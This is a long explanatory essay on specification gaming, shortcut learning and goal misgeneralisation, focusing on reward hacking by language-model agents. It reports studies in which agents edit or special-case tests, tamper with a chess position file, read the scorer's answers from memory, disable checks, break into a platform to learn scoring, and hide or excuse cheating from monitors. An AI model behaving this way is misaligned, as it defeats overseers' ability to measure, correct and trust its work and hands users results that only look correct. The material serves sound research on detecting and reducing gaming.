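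Their main example uses an agent that another team built to study learning by imitation. The agent moves through a simulated 3D landscape with obstacles and several coloured spheres, which it has to visit in a particular order. The order changes at random each episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. It gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for reaching a wrong sphere, and it can observe its rewards.

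During training, the agent was often paired with an expert bot that visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the expert, and to remember the order for the rest of the episode if the expert disappeared. Following earned no reward in itself, although a separate part of the training taught the agent to predict the expert's position. By the end of training, the agent typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first attempt.

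The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. A sensible agent would follow it at first, then start exploring after receiving negative rewards. This agent could still navigate, but it used that ability to keep following the anti-expert. It collected one negative reward after another and scored much lower than an agent that moved at random.

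For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view of the landscape upside down. The agent got stuck in one place and did nothing coherent. They don't count this as goal misgeneralisation, because the agent had lost the ability to do the task.

Shah and colleagues discuss making the training more varied without changing the reward. For the spheres, this would mean training with a wider range of partners, including unreliable ones. They tested the idea on CoinRun, a simple video game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, an agent trained on the normal game usually ignored it and ran to the end. An agent trained with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level learned to collect it wherever it was.

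It can be hard to tell whether the feedback was correct. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's preferences, gave detailed advice when someone asked how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" earned the same feedback as "give an informative answer to harmless questions". But the people who judged its answers during training were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness. If they would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the feedback itself was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the judges would have been divided, and Shah and colleagues do not decide between the two explanations.

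### The broad and narrow readings

Shah and colleagues present goal misgeneralisation as something that happens even when the specification is correct. Their main example may not qualify under the definition in DeepMind's 2020 post. There, Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, and an environment in which every partner is reliable is obviously flawed. Krakovna, Uesato, Kumar and Kenton co-wrote both works, and the two positions are compatible only because "specification" has a different meaning in each. In the 2022 paper, it means the scoring rule, which correctly penalised the agent for every wrong sphere.

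The terms overlap in other ways too. Geirhos and colleagues count reward hacking as a form of shortcut learning, and give the example of a program that paused Tetris to avoid losing. Shah and colleagues say that one can view image classifiers' shortcuts as goal misgeneralisation. In one of their examples, a classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies had learned to detect snow, because all its training photographs of wolves had snow in them.

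In its broad sense, "specification gaming" covers any trick that satisfies the written loss without doing what the designer wanted, whether or not the learner takes actions. The usual definition supports this reading because it mentions neither agents nor rewards. Rudner and Toner point out that even an ordinary image classifier is trained on a proxy objective. Its loss measures mistakes on a given set of labelled images, while the designer wants it to classify any image correctly. The horse detector did well on the proxy by relying on a tag.

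Lapuschkin and colleagues compare the horse detector with two systems that played games. One, examined in the same paper, was a network that played Atari Pinball without using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over a scoring switch. On a real machine, this nudging would probably have ended the game. The other was the CoastRunners boat. All three systems used an unintended feature of the data or game their designers had given them, and the designers could not have found the problem from the score.

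Even an ideal learner would use the tag, which further supports the broad reading. Suppose that the animal in a photograph is so blurred that the chance of its being a horse is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Suppose also that 20% of horse photographs have the tag, as in PASCAL, but only 0.1% of other photographs do (an invented figure). Seeing the tag multiplies the odds by 20/0.1 = 200, so the chance of a horse rises to 200/201, or about 99.5%. A classifier that ignored the tag would therefore have a higher loss on this collection. The tag resembles a loophole in a reward in that using it improves the score on the written objective.

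On a narrow reading, these are failures of generalisation. The photograph with the tag shows a horse, so "horse" is the answer the designer wanted, and the tag helps the classifier give it. The failure comes later, when the tag is missing or appears on a picture of something else. The CoastRunners boat failed to finish the race during training, while its score was going up. Testing the horse detector on new pictures with the original measure would reveal the problem, because its answer for the sports car would count as an error, but the boat's original score would not reveal its failure in any number of new races.

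The narrow reading also avoids a problem with the broad one, which counts the training data as part of the specification and so makes overfitting a form of gaming. On the broad reading, too few examples are a flaw in the specification, and a network that memorises them satisfies the written loss in an unintended way. Almost the only ordinary error left would be a failure to fit the training data, so the term would do little to help someone decide whether to collect more data or rewrite the objective.

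Supporters of the broad reading can reply that blaming the learner is just as unhelpful. Geirhos and colleagues note that a network cannot infer from the training data which of several successful rules people intended. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) reports that a different kind of model also picked up the horse watermark, and explains that the model "has no way of knowing" the feature would be unwanted later. The designer has to supply that information.

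That is a good argument for calling a shortcut a flaw in the training data, and even a specification failure in DeepMind's wide sense, but a weaker one for calling it gaming. The narrow reading of "gaming" seems more useful because it limits the word to cases where the bad outcome itself scores well.

### A test with fresh examples

Two checks separate most of these cases. The first is whether the suspect behaviour would still score well, by the stated rule, on unlimited fresh examples from the same source. If it would not, the system has overfitted. If it would, the second check is whether the labels or rewards match what the designer intended. The system has learned a shortcut if they match, and the objective is misspecified if they don't.

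The remedy for overfitting is more data of the same kind. For a shortcut it is data of a different kind, and for a misspecified objective it is different labels or rewards. In the earlier three-part sum, overfitting appears in the generalisation gap and misspecification in the specification gap. A shortcut appears in neither, because the sum assumes that all the data come from a single source.

| Case | Still scores on fresh examples? | Labels or rewards match the intention? | Diagnosis |
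|---|---|---|---|
| Network that memorised digits with shuffled labels | No | Not needed | Overfitting |
| Stars and moons | Yes | Yes | Shortcut |
| Smudge on the traffic-light tiles | Yes | Yes | Shortcut |
| Tag on horses, blue strips on aeroplanes | Yes | Yes | Shortcut |
| Cows on grass, wolves in snow | Yes | Yes | Shortcut |
| X-rays without lungs, silent recordings | Probably | Yes, if the diagnoses are right | Shortcut |
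| Cars in misleading surroundings | Probably, on ordinary web images | Mostly | Shortcut |
| Health costs | Yes | No | Misspecified objective |
| Amazon's recruiting tool | Unclear | No, if past hiring supplied the labels | Probably a misspecified objective |
| Bare poles marked "yes" | Yes | No, if the designer wants lamps | Misspecified objective |
| Spheres and CoinRun | Yes | Yes | Shortcut by an agent (goal misgeneralisation) |
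| InstructGPT's shoplifting advice | Probably | Unclear | Undecided |
| Pausing Tetris, nudging the pinball table | Yes | No, if the designer wants normal play | Misspecified objective |

The test is for diagnosing a failure, but whether a model has failed depends on what its designer wants. The tile classifier that marks bare poles works as intended if its designer wants to predict what most people would choose. The pinball network also works as intended if its designers only want a high score, and Lapuschkin and colleagues remark that its tactics are fine in an Atari game.

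A misspecified objective also doesn't always involve what people would naturally call gaming. The health algorithm fits the usual definition, since it was good at predicting cost, which its developers had trained it to predict, but missed the intended goal of predicting health needs. Its training also favoured the scores that did the harm. But it found no loophole, and the mistake was to treat a prediction of cost as a measure of need.

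The test also depends on how the source is defined. In the table, the horse detector's source is assumed to keep producing photographs like those in PASCAL, with the tag on a fifth of the horse images. If the source is all photographs of horses, the tag becomes rare, and relying on it no longer produces a good score. The detector would then fail the first check and count as overfitted, which may be what Lapuschkin and colleagues meant by the word. But if the source can be anything the designer cares about, every shortcut counts as overfitting, and the advice to collect more data of the same kind would be wrong. It is safer to define the source as the process that supplied the training examples, including its cameras, watermarks and reliable partners.

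## What counts as gaming when the task is given in words?

A language model that works as an agent gets its task in words, often with files and tests alongside. A programmer might ask one to write a function that checks whether a number is prime, and leave a set of tests in the same folder. Suppose one test mistakenly requires the function to report that 7 is not prime. A correct function fails that test, while the same function with an added exception for 7 passes every test but gives the wrong answer for 7.

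*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses this case to introduce its experiments on coding agents. An agent that adds the extra line passes the visible tests without doing the task, much as GenProg did with its empty list. But GenProg was a search that kept whatever passed more tests, whereas the language model has already finished training.

### Training rewards and instructions

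The simulated car had one reward, which both shaped its behaviour and measured it. A language model has at least two specifications. One is the set of rewards used in training, such as those for passing tests or pleasing human judges. Another is the set of instructions and checks that apply when the model is used.

METR notes in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models receive no reward for their scores on its tasks. It still uses the term reward hacking because it treats cheating on them as evidence that a model learned to cheat for higher rewards in training and that the behaviour has spread to similar situations.

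The agent that makes an exception for 7 is gaming the programmer's tests. Whether it ever gamed its training reward is a separate question. Training may have rewarded it for similar exceptions. Or training may have penalised every such exception, and the agent may be making one now because this task differs from those it trained on. In that case, it is gaming the programmer's tests but failing by the standard of its training.

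People without access to a model's training can rarely tell whether its gaming comes from exploits that training rewarded or from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not tell how much each contributed in the commercial models they tested, because they had no access to the models' training.

The two specifications need separate repairs. If the programmer corrects the test for 7, an exception no longer helps this agent, but the same model may still write exceptions when another customer's test is faulty. A change to the training could help every customer if its effect extends to tasks unlike those in training.

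An agent in use can also game its task without the kind of trial and error that led the simulated car to the forecourt. If it can read its tests or scoring program, it may work out a trick on the first attempt.

### The prompt as a proxy

A prompt leaves out much of what its author wants. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, call it a "lossy projection" of the user's intention. Users don't mention requirements they take for granted or options they have already rejected. On this view, the prompt is the proxy and the intention is the true objective, so an agent that follows the prompt to the letter but violates the intention is doing what a learner does when it exploits a reward formula. For example, an agent asked to maximise test coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests run, may write tests that run every line but check nothing.

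*AM-Bench* (2026) measures what happens when parts of a prompt are missing or ambiguous. When the constraints were unclear, agents completed almost as many tasks as they did with full instructions (2.1 percentage points fewer), but the share of runs that complied with the constraints fell by 73 points. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for information. A user is therefore more likely to notice a missing goal than a missing constraint, because an agent that lacks a constraint still returns a finished job. These constraint violations are not necessarily gaming, since an agent may break a rule it never received without gaining anything by it.

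Professional evaluators also leave things out of their instructions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests agents on CVE-Bench, where the task is to attack a practice server through one particular security flaw. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the old prompt never said the agent had to use that flaw. The same prompt banned looking up "any additional information" about the flaw, although the evaluators thought it reasonable to download the software's source code. CAISI has since revised the prompt on both points. An agent that crashed the server by some other method would now be breaking a written rule rather than exploiting an omission.

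A prompt is only partly comparable to a reward formula. The agent playing CoastRunners had no general knowledge from which to work out what a race is for. As METR notes, current language models can describe their designers' intentions fairly well, so they can often fill the gaps in a prompt as a human colleague would.

An agent can also game a task by breaking a rule stated in the prompt. If the programmer writes "do not modify the tests" and the agent modifies them so that they pass, it is gaming the tests and disobeying the prompt. The usual definition of specification gaming covers this case only if "the literal specification" means the check on the result, here the tests, rather than the prompt.

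### Games the model cannot win

One way to look for gaming is to give a model a task it can't do honestly, so that any success is suspicious. Palisade Research told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program much too strong for them. The models had access to the file that stored the position. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports the figures from the August 2025 revision of the study. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs and never won normally. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs.

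The released versions of two other models, o1 and o3-mini, attempted no hacks, but their runs often failed for technical reasons, so it is unclear whether they would have left the file alone or never got far enough to edit it. The judges who classified the runs disagreed on up to a quarter of them, and every result comes from a single task. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet began to hack only when the prompt emphasized the opponent's strength.

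In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) studied the effect of wording with a simpler game. The prompt described a game of tic-tac-toe in which the opponent already had two ways to complete a line and the model could block only one. It also described the files that ran the game and a command for editing them. With no further instruction, the three models always chose a legal move. When Malmqvist added to the prompt that the model always finds "a creative way to win, even when it looks hopeless", they proposed editing a file in 77.3% of their answers. No game or files existed, so the models were only stating what they would do.

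Probably not all of these answers were gaming. Someone who asks for a creative way to win a hopeless position has arguably invited the model to look outside the rules. Another version of the prompt told the models never to consider a move that would lead to losing, and they quit the game in more than half of their answers. Every legal move in that position loses to a perfect opponent, so quitting was a reasonable way to obey, though Malmqvist suggests it could be another form of specification gaming.

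### Tests that only cheating should pass

Zhong and colleagues tried to remove such doubts by making the instruction and the tests contradict each other. They started with programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and real software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, it changed a single expected answer. In the "conflicting" version, it added a copy of a test with a different expected answer, so that no ordinary program could pass both.

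This produced 103 impossible puzzles and 349 impossible bug fixes, each in both versions. For the bug fixes, the researchers threw out any altered tests that the program could pass with the original correct fix or with no fix at all. In the main experiments, they prompted agents to follow the written task, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. An agent that followed these instructions would score 0%.

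OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off bug fixes and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that recognised a particular test, or that counted how often a test had called it and changed its answer the second time. In one case, GPT-5 passed two contradictory tests by creating an object that the computer would treat as equal to any piece of text.

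Even here, a pass does not quite prove cheating. When the researchers hid the tests, so that agents could not tailor their code to them, the pass rate dropped to nearly zero, and most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs general enough to cope with the altered test.

The choice of prompt also changes what a pass means. In a separate comparison, the loosest prompt told agents both to follow the written task and to "pass all tests", although they could not do both. GPT-5 and o3 passed more than 85% of the conflicting puzzles with this prompt. The contradiction does not explain these rates, because they stayed above 85% when the researchers deleted the demand to pass all tests. With the strictest prompt, which told agents to stop if they found a flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3.

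### Cheating where honest work would do

Agents also cheat on tasks that they could attempt honestly. In one of METR's software and AI research tasks, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Its program instead searched the computer's memory for the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in every run on one task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems. Across all RE-Bench tasks, cheating was more than 43 times as common as on HCAST. METR suggests this may be because the model could read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, though those tasks were also harder.

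On another RE-Bench task, METR told o3 to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 runs with each wording. It did so in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt presented the task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences. Unclear instructions are therefore unlikely to explain the cheating. METR knows of only one human tester who cheated in a similar way, although testers earned more for higher scores. The testers did, however, have simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

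*BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and agents did not use them in 42.9% of runs. The same agent sometimes took a shortcut and sometimes didn't on tasks with the same structure, so a single run without a shortcut is weak evidence of how an agent will behave next time.

### Cheating in official evaluations

In 2025 CAISI searched its records of past evaluations for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, say a model cheats if it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators built it, so that the result is no longer a valid measure. This definition doesn't depend on what the model understood.

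They distinguish two kinds of cheating. In "solution contamination", a model finds information that gives away the answer, such as a published walkthrough of a hacking puzzle. In "grader gaming", it finds a solution that scores well without fulfilling the spirit of the task. Their figures are lower bounds and count only cheating that led to a successful solution.

| Evaluation | Kind of cheating | Share of runs |
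|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks through a given flaw) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

CAISI describes a case of grader gaming in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a program that stopped with an error because its data contained duplicates. The model disabled the line that checked for duplicates instead of removing them. The tests passed, but the bug was still there.

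Solution contamination is less obviously a failure. A customer with a broken program would probably be pleased if an agent found a ready-made repair online. The same search counts as cheating in CAISI's evaluations because the evaluators want to know whether the agent can repair bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

Attempts are much more common than successes. CAISI found that every model tried to guess the secret answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, and no guess was right. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports attempts by all five models tested. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. This figure isn't comparable with those in the table, because AISI includes failed attempts and any use of methods that the rules forbid.

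Agents may also go well beyond the task to find out how to score highly. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, seemed to have done so mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

### Errors that look like gaming

Language models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with a test, and some are easy to confuse with gaming. Invented examples based on the prime number task can illustrate the main kinds.

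| What the agent does | Passes the faulty test? | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a correct function and reports that the test for 7 is wrong | No | Honest success |
| Adds an exception for 7 because the test demands it | Yes | Gaming |
| Writes a function that wrongly calls 9 prime | No | Incompetent attempt |
| Writes a correct function and says that it passed every test, without running any | No | Invented fact |
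| Takes the test for a deliberate change to the task and adds an exception for 7 | Yes | Misread instruction |

In this case, an agent that games the tests and one that misreads the instruction produce identical code. Both would count as cheating under CAISI's definition, since either would spoil a measurement of how well the agent programs. The programmer has a reason to distinguish them, because a clearer instruction should correct a misreading but may not stop gaming.

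An agent may try to game a task and fail, or break a rule by mistake and appear to be gaming it. On one programming task, METR often saw agents wrongly assume that the answers were stored on the computer and write code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because training might have instilled the habit, but conceded that it isn't clearly cheating. On another task, the instructions allowed only a few mathematical operations. Agents often used forbidden ones and got very high scores because the scoring program was poor at detecting them. METR could not tell whether the agents were exploiting this weakness or had forgotten the rule, so it left the task out of its count.

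Using the impossible tests, Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more often on bugs whose original versions were easy. This is some evidence that gaming is not just a response to tasks that are too hard.

Invented facts are harder to classify because language models sometimes make things up even when no score is at stake. In the data entry test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, the model's made-up answer to the empty task file is therefore not proof of gaming on its own. But the model had first read the checking program and been told in the prompt that the check would be loose. The researchers also counted an answer as gaming only if it gave no sign that the task description was missing.

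A misreading is most likely when an instruction has several reasonable meanings. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified if the available information doesn't settle which meaning the user intended. An agent then has to guess, and it can guess wrong without gaining anything.

Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 had to update a piece of web software so that it stopped relying on two outdated setting names. The test had been altered so that it passed only if an outdated name took priority over its replacement. Claude wrote code that did this and explained that it was keeping the software compatible with older versions, which is a normal concern for programmers. A second model, acting as a monitor, accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether Claude was making an excuse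 for gaming the test or had misunderstood the task.

### What the agent writes while it works

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If that text describes a plan to fool the scoring program and the model then carries out the plan, the behavior is very unlikely to be accidental. The text is less useful when it contains nothing suspicious. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* distinguishes explicit hacking, which is visible in the written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the model gives plausible but made-up reasoning that hides the exploit.

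Researchers have reached different conclusions about how often a model's written reasoning reveals cheating. In an experiment by METR (2025), models received clues to the answers. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, its reasoning almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice. AISI found that models often wrote nothing about their cheating. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, varies how much reasoning it writes, and it rarely wrote any for the cheating action. These findings can both be true, since an agent can search the web for an answer without reasoning in writing first.

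Monitors depend on the agents' written reasoning to detect exploits. Belenky and colleagues tested language models as judges, set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs. The judges caught 62% of the exploits when they could read the agents' reasoning and 44% when they could see only the commands and their results. A much smaller detector that the team built caught 83% with the reasoning and 9% without it, or 23% if it was trained without the reasoning from the start. The agents had been told to hack, and another model had edited their reasoning to remove references to this, so the rates may be different for agents that cheat unprompted.

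### What the agent says when asked

After o3 had planned the trick with the fast program, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. This makes a misread instruction unlikely, because the model could evidently identify what the user wanted. But the answers don't prove that the model took this into account when it made the plan, because it produced them afterward, in response to a question that may itself suggest something is wrong.

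An answer that defends the action is even weaker evidence. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said its exploits were what the user intended. The models AISI questioned called their cheating wrong less than half the time, and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

An agent can also be aware of a shortcut without being aware that nobody wants it. *BAITBENCH* used a language model to check the runs where agents had cheated for signs of awareness. Six of the seven agents showed such signs in at least 88% of their cheating runs. The seventh, Kimi K2.5, showed none in 47.1% of its 34. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed awareness in 88.4% of its cheating runs, but it questioned the shortcut's validity in only 1.1% and presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut in 34.7% of its cheating runs and submitted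 the result anyway.

### What the agent does when it has an honest way out

An agent's behaviour can show whether it misread the task, and is harder to fake than an explanation. Zhong and colleagues gave agents the option of reporting a faulty task to a human, which ended the run at once. On the conflicting bug-fix tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, while Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. An agent that reports the fault has recognised it, so misreading can't explain most of the cheating by GPT-5 and o3 when they didn't have that option.

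However, the result has other possible explanations. An instruction about what to do with faulty tasks gives the agent a new reason to suspect that this task is faulty. Reporting a fault also ends the run, so an agent that does so early has no chance to try cheating after further failures.

Continued cheating is also hard to interpret, because an agent that has misread the task will see no reason to report a fault, and neither will one that prefers a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that the effect of offering an alternative to gaming depends on the task. When they told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, gaming in the data entry test fell to 7% for Grok and below 3% for every other model. A similar option reduced gaming less in their coding tests, and for some companies' models it made no difference on average or slightly increased gaming.

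### Comparing exploits with honest failures

A monitor that flags every disappointing run will catch all the gaming but will also flag many honest failures. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) therefore tested monitors on exploits and honest failures whose visible scores exceeded real progress by the same amount. Kezendirane labeled 60 runs from a small agent by replaying each one and then repairing its final state to see what would change.

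A small monitor gave exploits a higher suspicion score than honest failures in 64% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. A more capable monitor did so in 80% of pairs and flagged only 1 of 35 honest failures. Because the sample had only 14 exploits, the true value of the 80% figure could plausibly be between 66% and 93%.

In a later test, a small monitor that saw the complete record flagged all 25 exploits and none of 25 honest runs that resembled them. Yet its explanations described actions the agent had never taken, so a monitor's verdict can be correct even when its account of the run is false. A program with two fixed rules caught every known exploit, but someone who already knows what to look for has to write such rules.

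## Does gaming shrink as learners improve, the way error does?

Better learners usually make fewer ordinary errors. With more data, a larger model or a longer training run, the traffic-light classifier would normally get fewer new tiles wrong, provided the tiles come from the same source and the model doesn't overfit. These improvements can also help a learner find a flaw in its objective, so gaming may not decline the way error does.

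A longer training run gives a learner more chances to find a rare trick. But a better learner may also find an intended solution that used to be out of reach, and the trick may then offer no advantage. Which effect is larger depends on the task, and researchers have seen both in experiments.

### Nine flawed rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They paired each flawed reward with a "true" reward that represented the intended outcome, trained agents on the flawed reward alone, and then scored them by the true one. They mainly varied the size of the agent's neural network, and the largest had between 100 and 10,000 times as many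 parameters as the smallest.

| Environment | Flaw in the reward | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? | Was there a sudden shift? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed counts only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
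| COVID-19 | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes | No |

In the case where average speed replaces commuting time, the agent controls a car that must merge from a ramp onto a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. The highway cars then kept their speed, and because they far outnumbered the stopped car, the average speed went up.

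An example with invented figures shows how stopping on the ramp can raise the reward. Suppose there are ten cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the car on the ramp merges, all eleven travel at 80 km/h, so the average speed is 80 km/h. If it stops, the other ten travel at 100 km/h and the average is 1,000 ÷ 11, or about 91 km/h. But the designer wanted short journeys, and stopping can make the average journey longer. On a 10-kilometre trip, everyone's journey takes 7.5 minutes if the car merges. If it stops, ten drivers take 6 minutes each, but if the eleventh is stuck for an hour, the average rises to about 11 minutes.

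The change from merging to stopping happened abruptly at a certain network size. Pan and colleagues call this kind of change a phase transition and found four of them. Phase transitions make gaming hard to predict, because a designer who tested only small networks and extended the trend would have expected larger ones to merge as well.

In the COVID-19 case with a sudden shift, the larger network tightened social distancing rules earlier than the smaller one. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. But it also imposed strict rules when the public could see few signs of infection, and the flawed reward left out the resulting political damage.

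Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. One of them rewarded the Riverraid agent for surviving as long and shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's ordinary score. Larger networks steered better, so they survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, and the true reward rose along with the flawed one. However, some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

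These harmless results apply only to network size. Longer training with the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement first raised the true reward, then lowered it. In one traffic test, giving the agent finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward while the flawed reward stayed about the same.

Most of the flawed rewards correlated strongly and positively with the true reward, even in agents that had finished training, but gaming still occurred. Only the merging case had a negative correlation.

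The experiment shows that a more capable learner can do worse with the same flawed reward, but not how common this is, because the researchers chose the flaws. The count of five also depends on what they chose to call the true reward. In the insulin case, it was the expected cost of treatment. The larger networks used more insulin but reduced the patient's health risk more than the smaller ones did, so a patient who could afford the insulin would probably prefer the larger network.

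### Two curves that separate

The clearest measurements of how gaming develops during training come from language models that learn from a reward model, which predicts human judgements and supplies the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures what happens as a language model learns to score higher with its reward model.

Collecting as many human judgements as the experiment needed was too expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Its choices between pairs of answers served as training data for smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

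The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell, so that beyond some point the answers got worse while the measured reward got better. The size of this effect depends on how far the language model has moved from its starting point. A standard measure of that is the KL divergence, which is zero when the model's answers have the same probabilities as at the start and grows as they change. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores follow two simple formulas:

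best-of-n selection: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends downwards. Both depend on the proxy and the method, so they have different values in the two formulas. In best-of-n selection, where the proxy picks its favourite of n answers, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the first formula gives these results:

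| Answers per question (n) | KL divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this experiment, choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 10. Gao and colleagues derived the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still fitted. That makes the formula much more convincing than a curve fitted only to existing results.

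Random noise in the proxy would not normally make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of a gold score with variance 3 and independent noise with variance 1, both normally distributed. On average, 3/(3 + 1) = three quarters of any extra point on the proxy would then be real improvement and the rest luck. The proxy would overstate the improvement, but the gold score would still rise. If the gold score falls, either the noise is not normally distributed or the proxy makes systematic mistakes that optimisation can exploit.

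Larger reward models led to higher gold scores, and so did more training data once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data raised gold scores, but going through the same data four times made no difference. So reducing ordinary error in the reward model reduces gaming by the language model that learns from it.

With the proxy unchanged, a language model of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one of 1.2 billion, because it started from a better position. But the two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. This differs from the merging car, where larger networks did more harm. One possible reason is that both language models already wrote competent answers before this training, so the larger one didn't need to cross a threshold to reach the proxy's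 mistakes. Only two sizes were tested, so this finding is weaker than the ones about reward models.

Some newer methods train the language model directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. Correcting for answer length during training didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

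### Before and after training in reasoning

Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train language models to reason at length before answering, often on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes the models much better at such problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested whether it also makes them game their tasks more often.

They used eight settings, including the email and data entry tests. In a third, a customer service bot has to give every customer a link for rating its performance, and it can game its rating by leaving out the link when a customer is angry. In a fourth, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, such as a colleague's. Two more use coding problems, easy in one setting and hard in the other, with one incorrect test. The last two are multiple-choice tests. In one, according to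 the prompt, a particular wrong answer will earn the most points. In the other, the model has to choose between a harmful action with a high reward and a good action without one.

All the commercial models gamed their tasks at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 least often. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence about the companies' current models.

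The most informative comparison involved four pairs of models with publicly available parameters. In each pair, developers had made the second model by giving the first further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. For example, if the first model gamed 10% of its tasks, the second would game between 13.2% and 27%.

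The smallest increase, 32%, was between two OLMo models. The first had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of other reasoning models, so the two had more in common. The next smallest was 56%, between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. Averaged over the models, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. The rise may have been larger in coding because much of the reasoning training used coding tasks, where similar exploits could have earned rewards.

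Part of the increase may come from greater ability more than from a stronger tendency to game. The earlier models had trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that can't navigate the files can't game the check. The distinction doesn't change the result for users, but it matters when choosing a remedy.

Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. Six models had both a low and a high setting for reasoning effort, and all six gamed their tasks more often on the high setting. But for three the difference was within the margin of error, and every model had at least one test where it gamed less with more reasoning. The two Claude models could also answer without reasoning, and they gamed at least as often that way as they did with reasoning. Longer reasoning can help a model either notice an exploit or reconsider using it.

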